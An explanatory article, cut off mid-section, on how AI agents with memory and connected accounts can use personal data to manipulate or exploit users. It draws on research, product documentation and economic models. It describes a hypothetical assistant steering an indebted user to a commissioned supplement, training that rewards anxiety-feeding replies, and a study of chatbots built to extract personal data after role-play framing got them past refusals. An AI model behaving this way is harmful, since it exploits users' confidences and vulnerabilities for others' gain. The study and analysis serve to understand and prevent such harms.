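# How personalised AI agents can use personal data to manipulate users, and how law and design can prevent it

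## What does it mean for an AI agent to exploit a user through personal data?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses with a person and may also act for them, for example by searching, booking or buying. Examples include general assistants, shopping agents and companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Many agents have a memory that keeps information from past conversations for use in later ones, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Memory can make an agent much more useful, but it also gives the companies behind the agent, and anyone who pays those companies or misuses the agent, a way to influence people using what they have confided.

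In a hypothetical case, a woman has talked to the same assistant most evenings for six months. Its memory records that she sleeps badly, is behind on her rent, and trusts its advice more than her doctor's. Late one night, she asks what might help her sleep. The assistant recommends a supplement that costs $90 a month, describes its benefits in the words she once used about her own exhaustion, and mentions that she can pay in instalments. It doesn't mention a $10 product that works as well. The supplement's maker pays the assistant's owner a commission on each sale.

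Personalisation means adapting what a system says or does to the information it holds or infers about one user, which is called the user's profile. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this in terms of probability. An ordinary language model produces each word with a probability that depends on the words before it, p(next word | words so far). In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, p(next word | words so far, user). The extra term is neutral, since knowing the woman's budget could lead the model either to the $10 product or to the line about instalments. The paper does not assume that the user would endorse the outcome on reflection.

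The assistant's owner also has a data advantage over her, meaning that it knows things about itself and about her that she does not. She does not know about the commission, and she may not have noticed that she buys more readily at two in the morning, though her purchase history might show it.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing a belief or choice through any communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, often with a hidden aim. Exploitation is using a person's weakness or ignorance to gain at their expense. Manipulation and exploitation often occur together, as they do here, but either can occur alone. A lender who openly charges a desperate borrower a ruinous interest rate exploits without manipulating. An assistant that exaggerated the dangers of poor sleep to get the woman to see a doctor would manipulate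 her without anyone profiting from it.

Whether tailoring is helpful or exploitative depends on whose purpose the assistant serves when it chooses what to tell her, and on whether its advice would still persuade her if she knew how it was chosen. The amount of personal data used is a poor guide, because an honest assistant would draw on the same three facts. It would suggest the cheap product first because she is short of money, and it might urge her to see a doctor because the trouble has lasted for months. The advice would still persuade her if the assistant said, "I suggest this because it costs little," but not if it said, "I suggest this because its maker pays, and I mention instalments because you are broke."

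### The benefits, and the risks that come with them

Kirk and colleagues used earlier work on language models, recommender systems and social media to classify the ways personalised models might benefit or harm people.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the individual | Quicker answers; more useful answers; respect for the user's values; control over the system; a sense of empathy and company | Effort of giving feedback; dependency; reinforcement of existing biases; profiling; treating the system as human; loss of privacy |
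| For society | Better service for people whom current models serve badly; wider representation of views; broader participation in shaping models; productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; lost jobs; environmental costs |

Personalisation has substantial benefits. An AI tutor can start from what a pupil has already grasped, and a financial assistant can leave out products that don't suit someone's tolerance for risk. People who write in a dialect or a second language stand to gain from a system that learns how they express themselves. The argument for personalisation is also political, because without it a few developers and a small pool of paid raters decide what counts as a good answer for hundreds of millions of people. Kirk and colleagues cite a model that gave mostly Western examples when asked what a wedding looks like.

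They did not rank the entries by likelihood or severity, and they stress that benefits and risks are hard to separate. A company cannot simply keep the benefits and drop the risks, because a very useful model encourages over-reliance, and people reveal more private information to one that seems to understand them.

They also propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. The law forbids some kinds, companies set their own rules within the law, and users may personalise as they like within those rules. Their examples mostly concern what users might turn a model into, such as a source of extremist material. The sleepless woman has the opposite problem, because her assistant has adapted to her for somebody else's benefit.

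### Four places the harm can come from

She would lose the same money whoever arranged the recommendation, but the remedy depends on who did.

One party that might exploit users is the provider, the company that makes the model. It may want to sell its own services or keep people talking. Kirk and colleagues warn that providers could cultivate dependency as a business model, much as social media companies tune their feeds to hold users' attention for advertisers.

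In the example, the pressure comes from a third party, the supplement maker, which pays to have its product promoted as a sponsored product. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) surveys proposals in which advertisers bid on the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, on a place in a summary, or on influence over the model's fine-tuning, the further training that shapes its behaviour. A paid sentence can be labelled, but it is much harder to see what to label when an advertiser has paid to shape the model's general leanings.

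A malicious operator can also use an agent to exploit users. The operator deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, and may or may not be the provider. A fraudster could take a well-behaved model, present it as a sleep coach, and instruct it to find out which users are lonely and have savings. Kirk and colleagues list fraud that draws on "vulnerabilities and intimate knowledge of the user" among the malicious uses of personalised models.

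The harm may also come from training that nobody meant to be harmful. Suppose a company trains its assistant to produce conversations that users rate highly or return to. If anxious people return more often after replies that feed their anxiety, training will reinforce such replies, and the model may learn to give them mainly to the people who respond this way. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own good, is a familiar and milder related problem. Rules about sponsorship would not address the problem, and a rule that depends on intent might miss it too.

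### Where the idea came from

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined "market manipulation" for the way companies profit from consumers' mental shortcuts, as when a shop charges every customer $9.99 because buyers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) argued that firms which study each customer and personalise the whole encounter can go further by discovering a particular person's weaknesses and even triggering them. In a published response, Vladeck accepted this account of the power of digital marketing but thought that other factors might reduce the risk and that regulators could already do more than Calo acknowledged.

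The best-known case comes from politics. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica sold American campaigns microtargeting, which means sending different persuasive messages to different people based on data about them. According to the FTC (2019), the US consumer protection agency, the firm learned around the start of 2014 of research suggesting that Facebook profiles could predict personality. It went into business with Aleksandr Kogan, a developer whose Facebook app could still collect data from users' friends. Despite a promise to users that it would not download names or other identifiable information, the app collected the Facebook IDs of at least 250,000 users, along with IDs, names and other details from between 50 and 65 million of their friends. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. The FTC found the promise deceptive and ordered the firm to delete the data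 and everything built on it.

That ruling concerned how the company got the data, not whether its messages moved voters. The main testimony for the messages' power came from the company's own chief executive, who boasted of a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that having a profile of someone does not mean having a message that works on them. They still call it "incontrovertible" that the efforts worked at some level, but their evidence doesn't support that much confidence because they give no measurement of any effect on votes.

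Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described the mechanism. A nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts their behaviour without forbidding anything or much changing the incentives, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne. Yeung compared a speed hump, which is the same for every driver, including ambulance drivers, with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore a suggestion from Google Maps, but it then works out a new one from the car's new position and live traffic data. A hypernudge is a nudge of this second type. The system adjusts the choices it offers each person to that person's behaviour and to trends in the whole population, and it passes the data back to whoever designed it. One such design can reach millions of people at once, and Yeung doubted that asking each of them for consent would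 make it legitimate.

Susser and colleagues then tried to explain what is wrong with such practices. They argue that one can influence people by changing their options or their understanding of those options. Rational persuasion does either openly and leaves the decision to the other person. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, yet its victims know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in. Manipulation interferes with how a person decides. They write that manipulated people feel played, whereas coerced people feel used. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

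### Must manipulation be hidden?

"Covertly" is the disputed word. Susser and colleagues defend it with two examples about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of the drinker, who knows they are being tempted and gives in. In the second, different friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they expect the drinker to see them, and the drinker stays sober. The second group has manipulated the drinker, even though the result is better, because the drinker believed they had made the decision entirely on their own.

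Critics answer that manipulation is often obvious to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, observes that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the digital example of Zaire, an expert in online targeting who is about to turn thirty and starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues reply to cases of this type that the target was coerced if she could not resist, and was moved by bad reasons if she could. That seems strained for Zaire, because nobody threatened her or offered her any reasons.

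Klenk's other argument is stronger. If manipulation has to be hidden, then the same sales talk manipulates a customer who doesn't notice what the salesman is doing, but not one who does. The obvious policy would then be to train the public to be more alert, which would excuse the salesman.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. This definition is broad enough to include parents coaxing small children, which Klenk accepts by treating manipulation as not always wrong. It is useful for analysing AI agents because a system trained only to produce sales or long conversations takes no account of the user's reasons, whether or not anyone wanted to conceal anything. But the definition requires a manipulator who wants something,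 so applying it to an AI agent means either granting that software can have aims or attributing the carelessness to the company that chose the training target.

The two accounts differ on how much it would help for the assistant to label its recommendation "sponsored". For Susser and colleagues, the label reveals the payment but not that the assistant used her exhaustion and debts to choose its wording. For Klenk, the label changes little as long as the assistant uses whatever wording sells. Legislators have had to draw their own line, and a working definition in which the aim is "often" hidden allows for both views.

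### What conversation changes

Calo, Yeung, and Susser and colleagues were writing about feeds, search results and advertisements. People tell chatbots things they would not usually tell a search page, such as that they are lonely, and how they say it is also informative. In a University of Cambridge summary, Yaqub Chaudhary calls what people reveal in conversation, and the inferences a system can draw from it in real time, "far more intimate than just records of online interactions". The agent's manner encourages such disclosure. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) traces misplaced trust and emotional reliance to the supportive, empathic-sounding replies that also make these systems pleasant to use.

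A conversation also lets the agent adapt to each thing the user says, which a printed advertisement cannot do. When the woman objects that $90 is a lot, the agent can address that objection in its next reply, much as the navigation system reroutes a driver who missed a turn.

AI agents deliver advice and promotion in the same voice. A traditional results page separates advertisements from unpaid links, but as *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) notes, a language model can blend the two into one passage, and a company paid per click has an incentive to blur them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and many participants named biased answers, lower quality or manipulation as drawbacks. Most of them came to view the advertisements negatively only after the questionnaire asked about the products. They may not have noticed the advertisements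 earlier, or the questions may have prompted the complaints.

Two recent arguments build on these features. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Chaudhary and Penn predict a market in forecasts of what people will soon want. Whereas social media companies sell users' attention, companies in an intention economy would use conversation to forecast a person's plans, sell the forecast while the plans are still forming, and steer the conversation towards the buyer's product. Their example is an assistant that recalls that a user felt overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had discussed. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention and an Apple framework that predicts what a user may do next. This is weak evidence of a market, because any competent assistant has to work out what its user intends. The researchers themselves also described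 the intention economy in late 2024 as an "aspiration" of the industry.

The other argument is about trust. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the "fake friend dilemma" in a discussion of advertising in conversational search. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) widened it to any situation in which people trust an agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs. The harms Erickson lists are covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. The 2025 paper used speculative examples, so it doesn't show how common the situation is, but it helps explain why a label might not protect the woman in the example. She could read and understand the word "sponsored" and still buy the supplement because the recommendation came from the agent she talks to every evening.

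## What do AI agents know about their users, and how do they learn it?

The sleepless woman had mentioned her rent months before the night she asked for help. The language model did not retain this, because a model does not ordinarily change between conversations. Separate software stored the remark and supplied it to the model again when it seemed relevant.

An agent can get personal data in four ways. Users volunteer information, and the agent can ask questions that lead them to say more. It can read accounts they connect to it, such as their email, calendar or bank. It can also infer facts that nobody stated.

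### The path of one remark

If a user types, "I'm behind on the rent again and I can't sleep," the model receives this sentence along with the rest of the conversation and writes a reply.

The memory system then selects what to keep. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, the model saved short notes during the conversation, such as "User is behind on rent." OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the newer method, in which a background process reads many past chats and combines them into an updated picture of the user. The process also revises old entries, so that a planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a past one after its date passes.

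ChatGPT stores the notes it saves about a user in that user's account, separately from the chats they came from. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the note. Users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but does not delete the original source.

Months later she asks what might help her sleep. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context from it is likely to improve the answer. In describing this, OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT finds that context. The research system in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) ranked past conversations by the words they shared with the new one and gave recent conversations more weight. With that method, the word "sleep" could bring back her old remark, along with her mention of the rent.

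The software then adds the retrieved text to the model's input, next to the user's question. In practice, these lines are the "user" term in Kirk and colleagues' formula. The model processes them like the rest of its input, and they change which words it is likely to produce.

In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a diver asks ChatGPT what to buy to get automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, but with memory it names the diver's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a particular trigger by its product code. Links to the sources of a personalised answer may appear below it, but OpenAI warns that they may not show everything that shaped the answer. The woman might therefore never learn that the assistant mentioned instalments because of her rent.

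A developer could instead fine-tune a model on one person's preferences by collecting answers that she liked and disliked and training the model further on them. This would change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Her tastes would then affect every answer without any retrieval, but there would be no list from which someone could delete the line about her rent. Each user would also need a separate set of weights, or at least a separate add-on, whereas with memory everyone can share one model. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to keep training a model on each new user's data.

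Woodward (2026), a vice-president at Google, writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini, the company's assistant, found his licence plate number in one of his photos. He writes that Google trains the model to find the number when he asks, not to know it. Memory and training still overlap somewhat, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting that allows this is on. Something a user says can therefore also influence the model that everyone shares.

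### What people say, and what the system keeps

What people confide to chatbots also has commercial value. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) notes that chatbot providers now target advertising, so they can use guesses about who their users are.

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT kept from such conversations, in a study presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Participants requested copies of their data, including chat histories, from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and donated them to the study. The paper covers 80 of these people, mostly from Europe and the United States and nearly three-quarters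 of them men. The researchers searched the files for traces of the tool that saves memories and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80.

Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but probably not enough to reverse the result.

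GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled the contents of the memories. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries. In 7% it found the kinds of data the law protects most strictly, such as health information, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive facts unless the user asked. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories. The 28% figure is rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. It is also probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would include almost anything stored under a named account.

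The model also detected psychological information in 52% of entries, and its judgements on this matched the annotators' 93% of the time. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT for advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short, much like the woman in the example. Most of the psychological entries were less intimate. About 73% of them contained "desires", a category that includes everyday preferences and goals.

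These percentages are based on notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, but OpenAI has since moved to background synthesis. According to the technology site Thurrott, the change began on 4 June 2026 for paying users in the United States. In OpenAI's own tests, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the new system recalled facts correctly 82.8% of the time, up from 67.9% for the 2025 version. The study would now be harder to repeat because the new system works mainly from a continually updated summary instead of a list of separate notes, and the version of the summary that users can see may leave details out.

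### What people are led to say

ChatGPT's memory stored what came up in conversation. An operator could also instruct an agent to seek personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports a randomised experiment that tested how well this works. The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three openly available models with four sets of standing instructions. Each of the 502 participants chatted with one of the bots about any topic they liked. They knew that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, but learned its full purpose only afterwards. Software then counted the personal details they had revealed, using 103 categories.

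| Chatbot | What its instructions told it to do | Personal details revealed | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Almost none | Low perceived risk; few false details |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information in every exchange | Most, about level with user-benefit | High perceived risk; many false details |
| User-benefit | Answer the request, then ask for personal information | Most, about level with direct | High perceived risk; many false details |
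| Reciprocal | Do the same, but with empathy, relatable stories and promises of confidentiality | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Trusted about as much as benign; few false details |

Blunt questioning produced the most data, but some of it was false. Zhan and colleagues took a sample of the participants who admitted giving false details, checked their answers against their Prolific records, and confirmed that 40 had done so. Of these 40, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit bot and only four to a reciprocal one. One participant said of a direct bot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Participants described the reciprocal bots as supportive and natural, although a few found the bots' stories inauthentic.

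The direct and user-benefit bots collected significantly more information than the reciprocal bot, so the experiment does not show that a sympathetic manner extracts the most. The researchers still call the reciprocal style the "clear winner", which is reasonable if the operator is a fraudster who needs accurate details from someone who suspects nothing.

People were much more likely to disclose personal details in conversation than on a form. When the researchers showed people a form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, 24% filled in anything. More than 90% of those who talked to the data-seeking bots disclosed something, and some also revealed details about friends and relatives, who had no say in it.

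Setting up such a bot took little skill. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, but complied when the researchers told them to play an investigator or detective building a profile. The largest of the three, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, drew out more personal data than the two small ones, partly by asking several questions at once. All three are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models might refuse more often or ask more skilfully. The participants were paid volunteers in a study that took about 20 minutes, so the results cannot show how disclosure grows when people use an agent they chose themselves over several days.

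### What connected accounts add

An agent can learn facts from a connected account that the user never typed into a chat and may not remember. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets people in the United States link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI opened it to Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026 and to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Once an account is linked, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or move money. It also keeps "financial memories" of what users tell it about their money, such as a loan from their parents.

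In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks ChatGPT for help saving a little more. ChatGPT offers general tips when it lacks access to the user's financial accounts, but with access it reports that the user has spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks since February and suggests a cap of $450 a month. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, point out that both answers give the same basic advice, to spend less and automate savings. They class financial memories as context-based personalisation, in which an agent adapts the framing and emphasis of its advice to the user's circumstances and values.

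In January 2026, Google launched a broader feature, Personal Intelligence, for paying subscribers in the United States. It is off by default, but users can turn it on to let Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google's help page also lists Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping. When Woodward needed tyres for the family minivan, Gemini included an all-weather option and mentioned road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that Google was bringing the feature to cars by October 2026. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced in November that Tasks, a Gemini feature that acts on users' behalf, was now free in six countries and worked more closely with Google's mail and office apps.

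Mailboxes and photo libraries also contain information about other people. Google's help page says that Gemini can use insights about a user's relationships and the "people in your world", who may not know that their messages can be used this way.

Disconnecting an account does not erase everything the agent learned from it. A Gemini user who wants to remove a fact has to disconnect the app it came from and delete every chat that mentions it, because Gemini could retrieve the fact from either source. When a user disconnects a bank from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but figures that ChatGPT quoted stay in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations.

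### What a model can work out from ordinary text

Language models can guess facts about a writer because their training text links places, prices, events and turns of phrase to particular kinds of people. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyses a short post that doesn't state the writer's city or age. The post mentions heavy traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The vocabulary suggests the Gulf, and the Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. Someone who was between 12 and 17 in 2010 would be between 28 and 33 in 2026.

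Researchers were predicting personal traits from writing long before chatbots existed, but language models made it much easier. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could recover attributes such as location, income and education from a person's posts in a single pass. GraphProfiler's method adds a record of where each guess comes from. It extracts people, places, jobs and worries from each post, links them in a network, and searches the network for clues to one attribute at a time.

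Khan and colleagues tested the newer method with GPT-4o. On invented post histories for 269 users, it inferred eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, with 86.7% accuracy. On real comments by 208 Reddit users, with direct statements of the answers filtered out, it was correct about age for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. The older method, which gives the model all the text at once, scored slightly higher on the invented histories and clearly higher on Reddit, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

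The posts that GraphProfiler cited for a typical guess made up about 3% of a Reddit user's history. Removing those posts would give some protection, but users would have to know which ones to remove. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that people who try to remove sensitive details from their messages by hand often miss some because the work is tedious. Removing names and addresses would not be enough, since a complaint about a university deadline can reveal someone's age.

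Purchases can also be evidence about a user. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that a bank already uses in routine marketing analysis. A language model infers what a pattern of transactions suggests about a customer, and the bank applies the answer to everyone who shows that pattern, so the cost does not rise with the number of customers. The paper acknowledges that this resembles a privacy attack on the same records. Although the system is not a chatbot, an agent with access to a user's bank account could use the same kind of evidence.

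Chat histories allow an even wider range of guesses. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* used software to process up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, with at most four messages from each conversation. The software made inferences about participants' identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

### How often the guesses are wrong

A high success rate can overstate how well a model infers personal details. Khan and colleagues counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, and accepted a broader region in place of a town. A model can also score well by guessing the most common answer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested how well Gemini could profile people from the advertisements they had seen. Answering "employed full-time" for everyone would have been right 57% of the time. Gemini put 41% of people in the right age bracket,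 compared with 21% for always choosing the most common one, and its errors averaged less than one bracket. Both models and human judges struggled to infer income.

Personality is harder to infer than age or sex. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier system that predicted personality from more than 3 million job interview transcripts, with an average correlation of r = 0.37, which means the predictions accounted for roughly 14% of the variation between people. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) suggests that personality is hard to infer partly because people rarely show traits such as a tendency to find fault with others unless a question brings them out. On this evidence, claims that an agent can read a user's character from casual conversation are overstated, although a long history might reveal more than an interview.

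Memory systems make mistakes. When Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ChatGPT's saved memories with what users had written, it rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. In one weakly supported memory, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. Woodward warns that Gemini might similarly conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when they love their son and go to watch him play.

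Inaccurate guesses can still be profitable. Suppose that 5% of a million users are in serious debt, and that a model correctly identifies 85% of them but also wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It would flag 42,500 people who are in serious debt and 142,500 who are not. Only 23% of the people flagged would be in serious debt, but that is more than four times the rate among all users, so a company selling expensive loans could still find the list well worth using.

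Most of the people targeted would get offers based on a false belief about them and would have little chance to correct it. A golfer's parent can tell Gemini, "I don't like golf", because golf keeps appearing in its suggestions. But someone wrongly marked as being in debt might see only a loan offer, not the guess behind it.

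## Why does knowing more about a person give an agent power over them?

A list of debtors can help a lender choose whom to approach even if it is mostly wrong. Sellers can also use personal data to decide who gets a recommendation, which argument to make and what price to charge. Economic theory offers an account of how each of these works, which readers can follow using small examples with invented numbers.

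### Choosing whom to recommend to

Suppose that a supplement suits 30 of every 100 users, and that the assistant knows which ones because users have told it about their sleep. The users know only the 30% figure. They will buy the supplement if a recommendation leaves them at least 50% sure that it suits them.

Suppose a product suits 30 of an assistant's 100 users, and users buy it only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. An honest assistant would recommend it to those 30 users. An assistant that earns a commission would sell more by also recommending it to 30 users it doesn't suit. Anyone who gets a recommendation then has a 50% chance of being someone the product suits, so all 60 buy. In general, if users need a probability of at least t before they buy, the assistant can sell to a share 0.3/t of them, which is 60% when t is 0.5 and 40% when t is 0.75.

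*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. The judge perfectly follows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation in full but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The best investigation for the prosecutor clears four-sevenths of the innocent defendants and incriminates everyone else. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

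The judge knows what the prosecutor is doing, and the supplement's buyers would still buy if they knew the assistant's rule. The assistant therefore exploits the buyers' ignorance without bypassing their judgement. If a bad purchase harms a user as much as a good one helps, the 30 good and 30 bad purchases cancel out, and users as a group gain nothing from the advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who does much the same by telling some customers not to buy, which makes the others more willing to buy.

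The assistant can use data about users' caution as well as their sleep. Suppose half the users are trusting and buy when they are 50% sure, and half are cautious and need to be 75% sure. If the assistant can't tell them apart, its best rule is to recommend the supplement to 40% of everyone. Recommending it to 60% would lose all the cautious users and sell to only 30% overall. If the assistant can tell them apart, it sells to 60% of the trusting users and 40% of the cautious ones, which averages 50%.

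The improvement harms the trusting users. Before, 40 of every 100 trusting users bought the supplement, and it suited 30 of them. Now 60 buy it, and it still suits only 30. When the assistant couldn't tell trusting users from cautious ones, it had to satisfy the cautious users, who were harder to satisfy, and this protected the trusting users.

### Choosing the pitch

An agent can also use a profile to choose which argument to make. Suppose three pitches for the supplement focus on energy at work, value for money and natural ingredients. Each pitch fits a different third of users, and persuades 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. An agent that gives everybody the same pitch succeeds 26.7% of the time. If it instead uses profiles to choose each user's pitch, and chooses the right one with probability q, its success rate is 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.8.

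The value of the profile depends on how persuasive the agent would be without it. If a generic argument already persuades half of all users, tailoring helps only when q exceeds 0.8, and even a perfect profile would raise the rate only from 50% to 60%. An agent whose generic arguments work well has less to gain from knowing its audience, which may be one reason tailoring has added little in many experiments.

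Inaccurate profiles may be another reason. Models are poor at inferring personality, so 0.8 looks optimistic for a pitch that depends on the user's character. It is more plausible for a pitch that depends on something the user has said outright, such as being behind on the rent.

Conversation can partly replace a profile. If each attempt had an independent chance of working and no user lost patience, an agent that knew nothing about its users but tried all three pitches in turn would persuade 67.6% of them. This is more than an agent with a perfect profile would persuade in a single attempt.

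### Setting the price

Suppose four people value a product at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and it costs nothing to supply. A seller that must charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging $6. Three people buy, the seller earns $18, and the buyers together get $6 more in value than they pay ($4 for the first and $2 for the second).

A seller that knows all four valuations can charge each person exactly what the product is worth to them, and so earn $28. The fourth person now gets the product, which raises the total benefit from $24 to $28. Economists call this outcome efficient, even though the buyers keep none of the benefit. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) traces the analysis to Arthur Pigou's 1920 work.

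Partial knowledge can raise or lower the buyers' share. In the table, the seller can sometimes tell only which of two groups a buyer belongs to.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $6 for all | $18 | $6 |
| Whether a buyer is in the $10 and $6 group or the $8 and $4 group | $6 and $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Whether a buyer is in the $10 and $4 group or the $8 and $6 group | $10 and $6 | $22 | $2 |
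| Everything | $10, $8, $6 and $4 | $28 | $0 |

In the second row, the seller would earn $8 from the $8 and $4 group whether it charged $8 or $4. The table shows the result if it charges $4.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, showed that when a single seller faces many buyers, some way of grouping the buyers can produce any division of the benefit in which buyers don't lose, the seller earns at least its single-price profit, and the total doesn't exceed what is possible. With many buyers at each of the four valuations, buyers could keep anything from nothing to $10 for every four people, depending on the grouping. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found that a claim about random prices in the published argument fails under the original paper's definition, and proposed a new definition to repair it. Grouping helps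 buyers less reliably when a seller offers several products of different quality. According to *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation* (2024), buyers then do best with no grouping if demand is sensitive enough to price.

It therefore matters who decides what the seller learns. The seller would choose the last row of the table. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) finds that letting buyers decide never helps them against a monopolist if they can only reveal everything or nothing, as when they allow or refuse tracking. A buyer who reveals everything pays the full amount the product is worth to them, and the seller draws conclusions about buyers who reveal nothing.

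Disclosing only some information can help. If the fourth person could prove only that they belonged to a group with little to spend, as students do with a student card, the seller could charge them $4 and everyone else $6. It would earn $22 and nobody would be worse off. Partial disclosure is hard with an assistant that has read someone's entire chat history, because the user can't choose which conclusions it draws.

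Competition can also reverse the result. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives published a model in 1988 in which two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and customers prefer the nearer one. In Rhodes and Zhou's numerical version, each shop charges 1 if both set a single price for everyone. If both shops know where everyone lives, the farther shop will cut its price to zero to win a customer, so the nearer one can charge only for the convenience of being close. Someone a quarter of the way along the street then pays 0.5, and nobody pays more than 1.

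Rhodes and Zhou found that this result depends on how many people would buy if firms charged everyone the same price. If nearly everyone would, competing firms that personalise their prices tend to earn less, and buyers as a whole gain. If costs are high and many people would go without, personalisation can raise profits and hurt buyers, partly because some people want only one firm's product and that firm can charge them as a monopolist would. Buyers can fare worse when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. An assistant that someone has confided in for six months might well be the only seller with that data.

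### When users don't know what the platform knows

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models users who, unlike the buyers in the recommendation and price examples, don't understand the system they are dealing with.

In the paper's model, a platform offers a user one product at a time from a range of good and bad ones. Someone who keeps buying a bad product normally discovers its faults eventually, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early. A sleep supplement could be glossy too, if poor sleep often improves on its own in the first few weeks.

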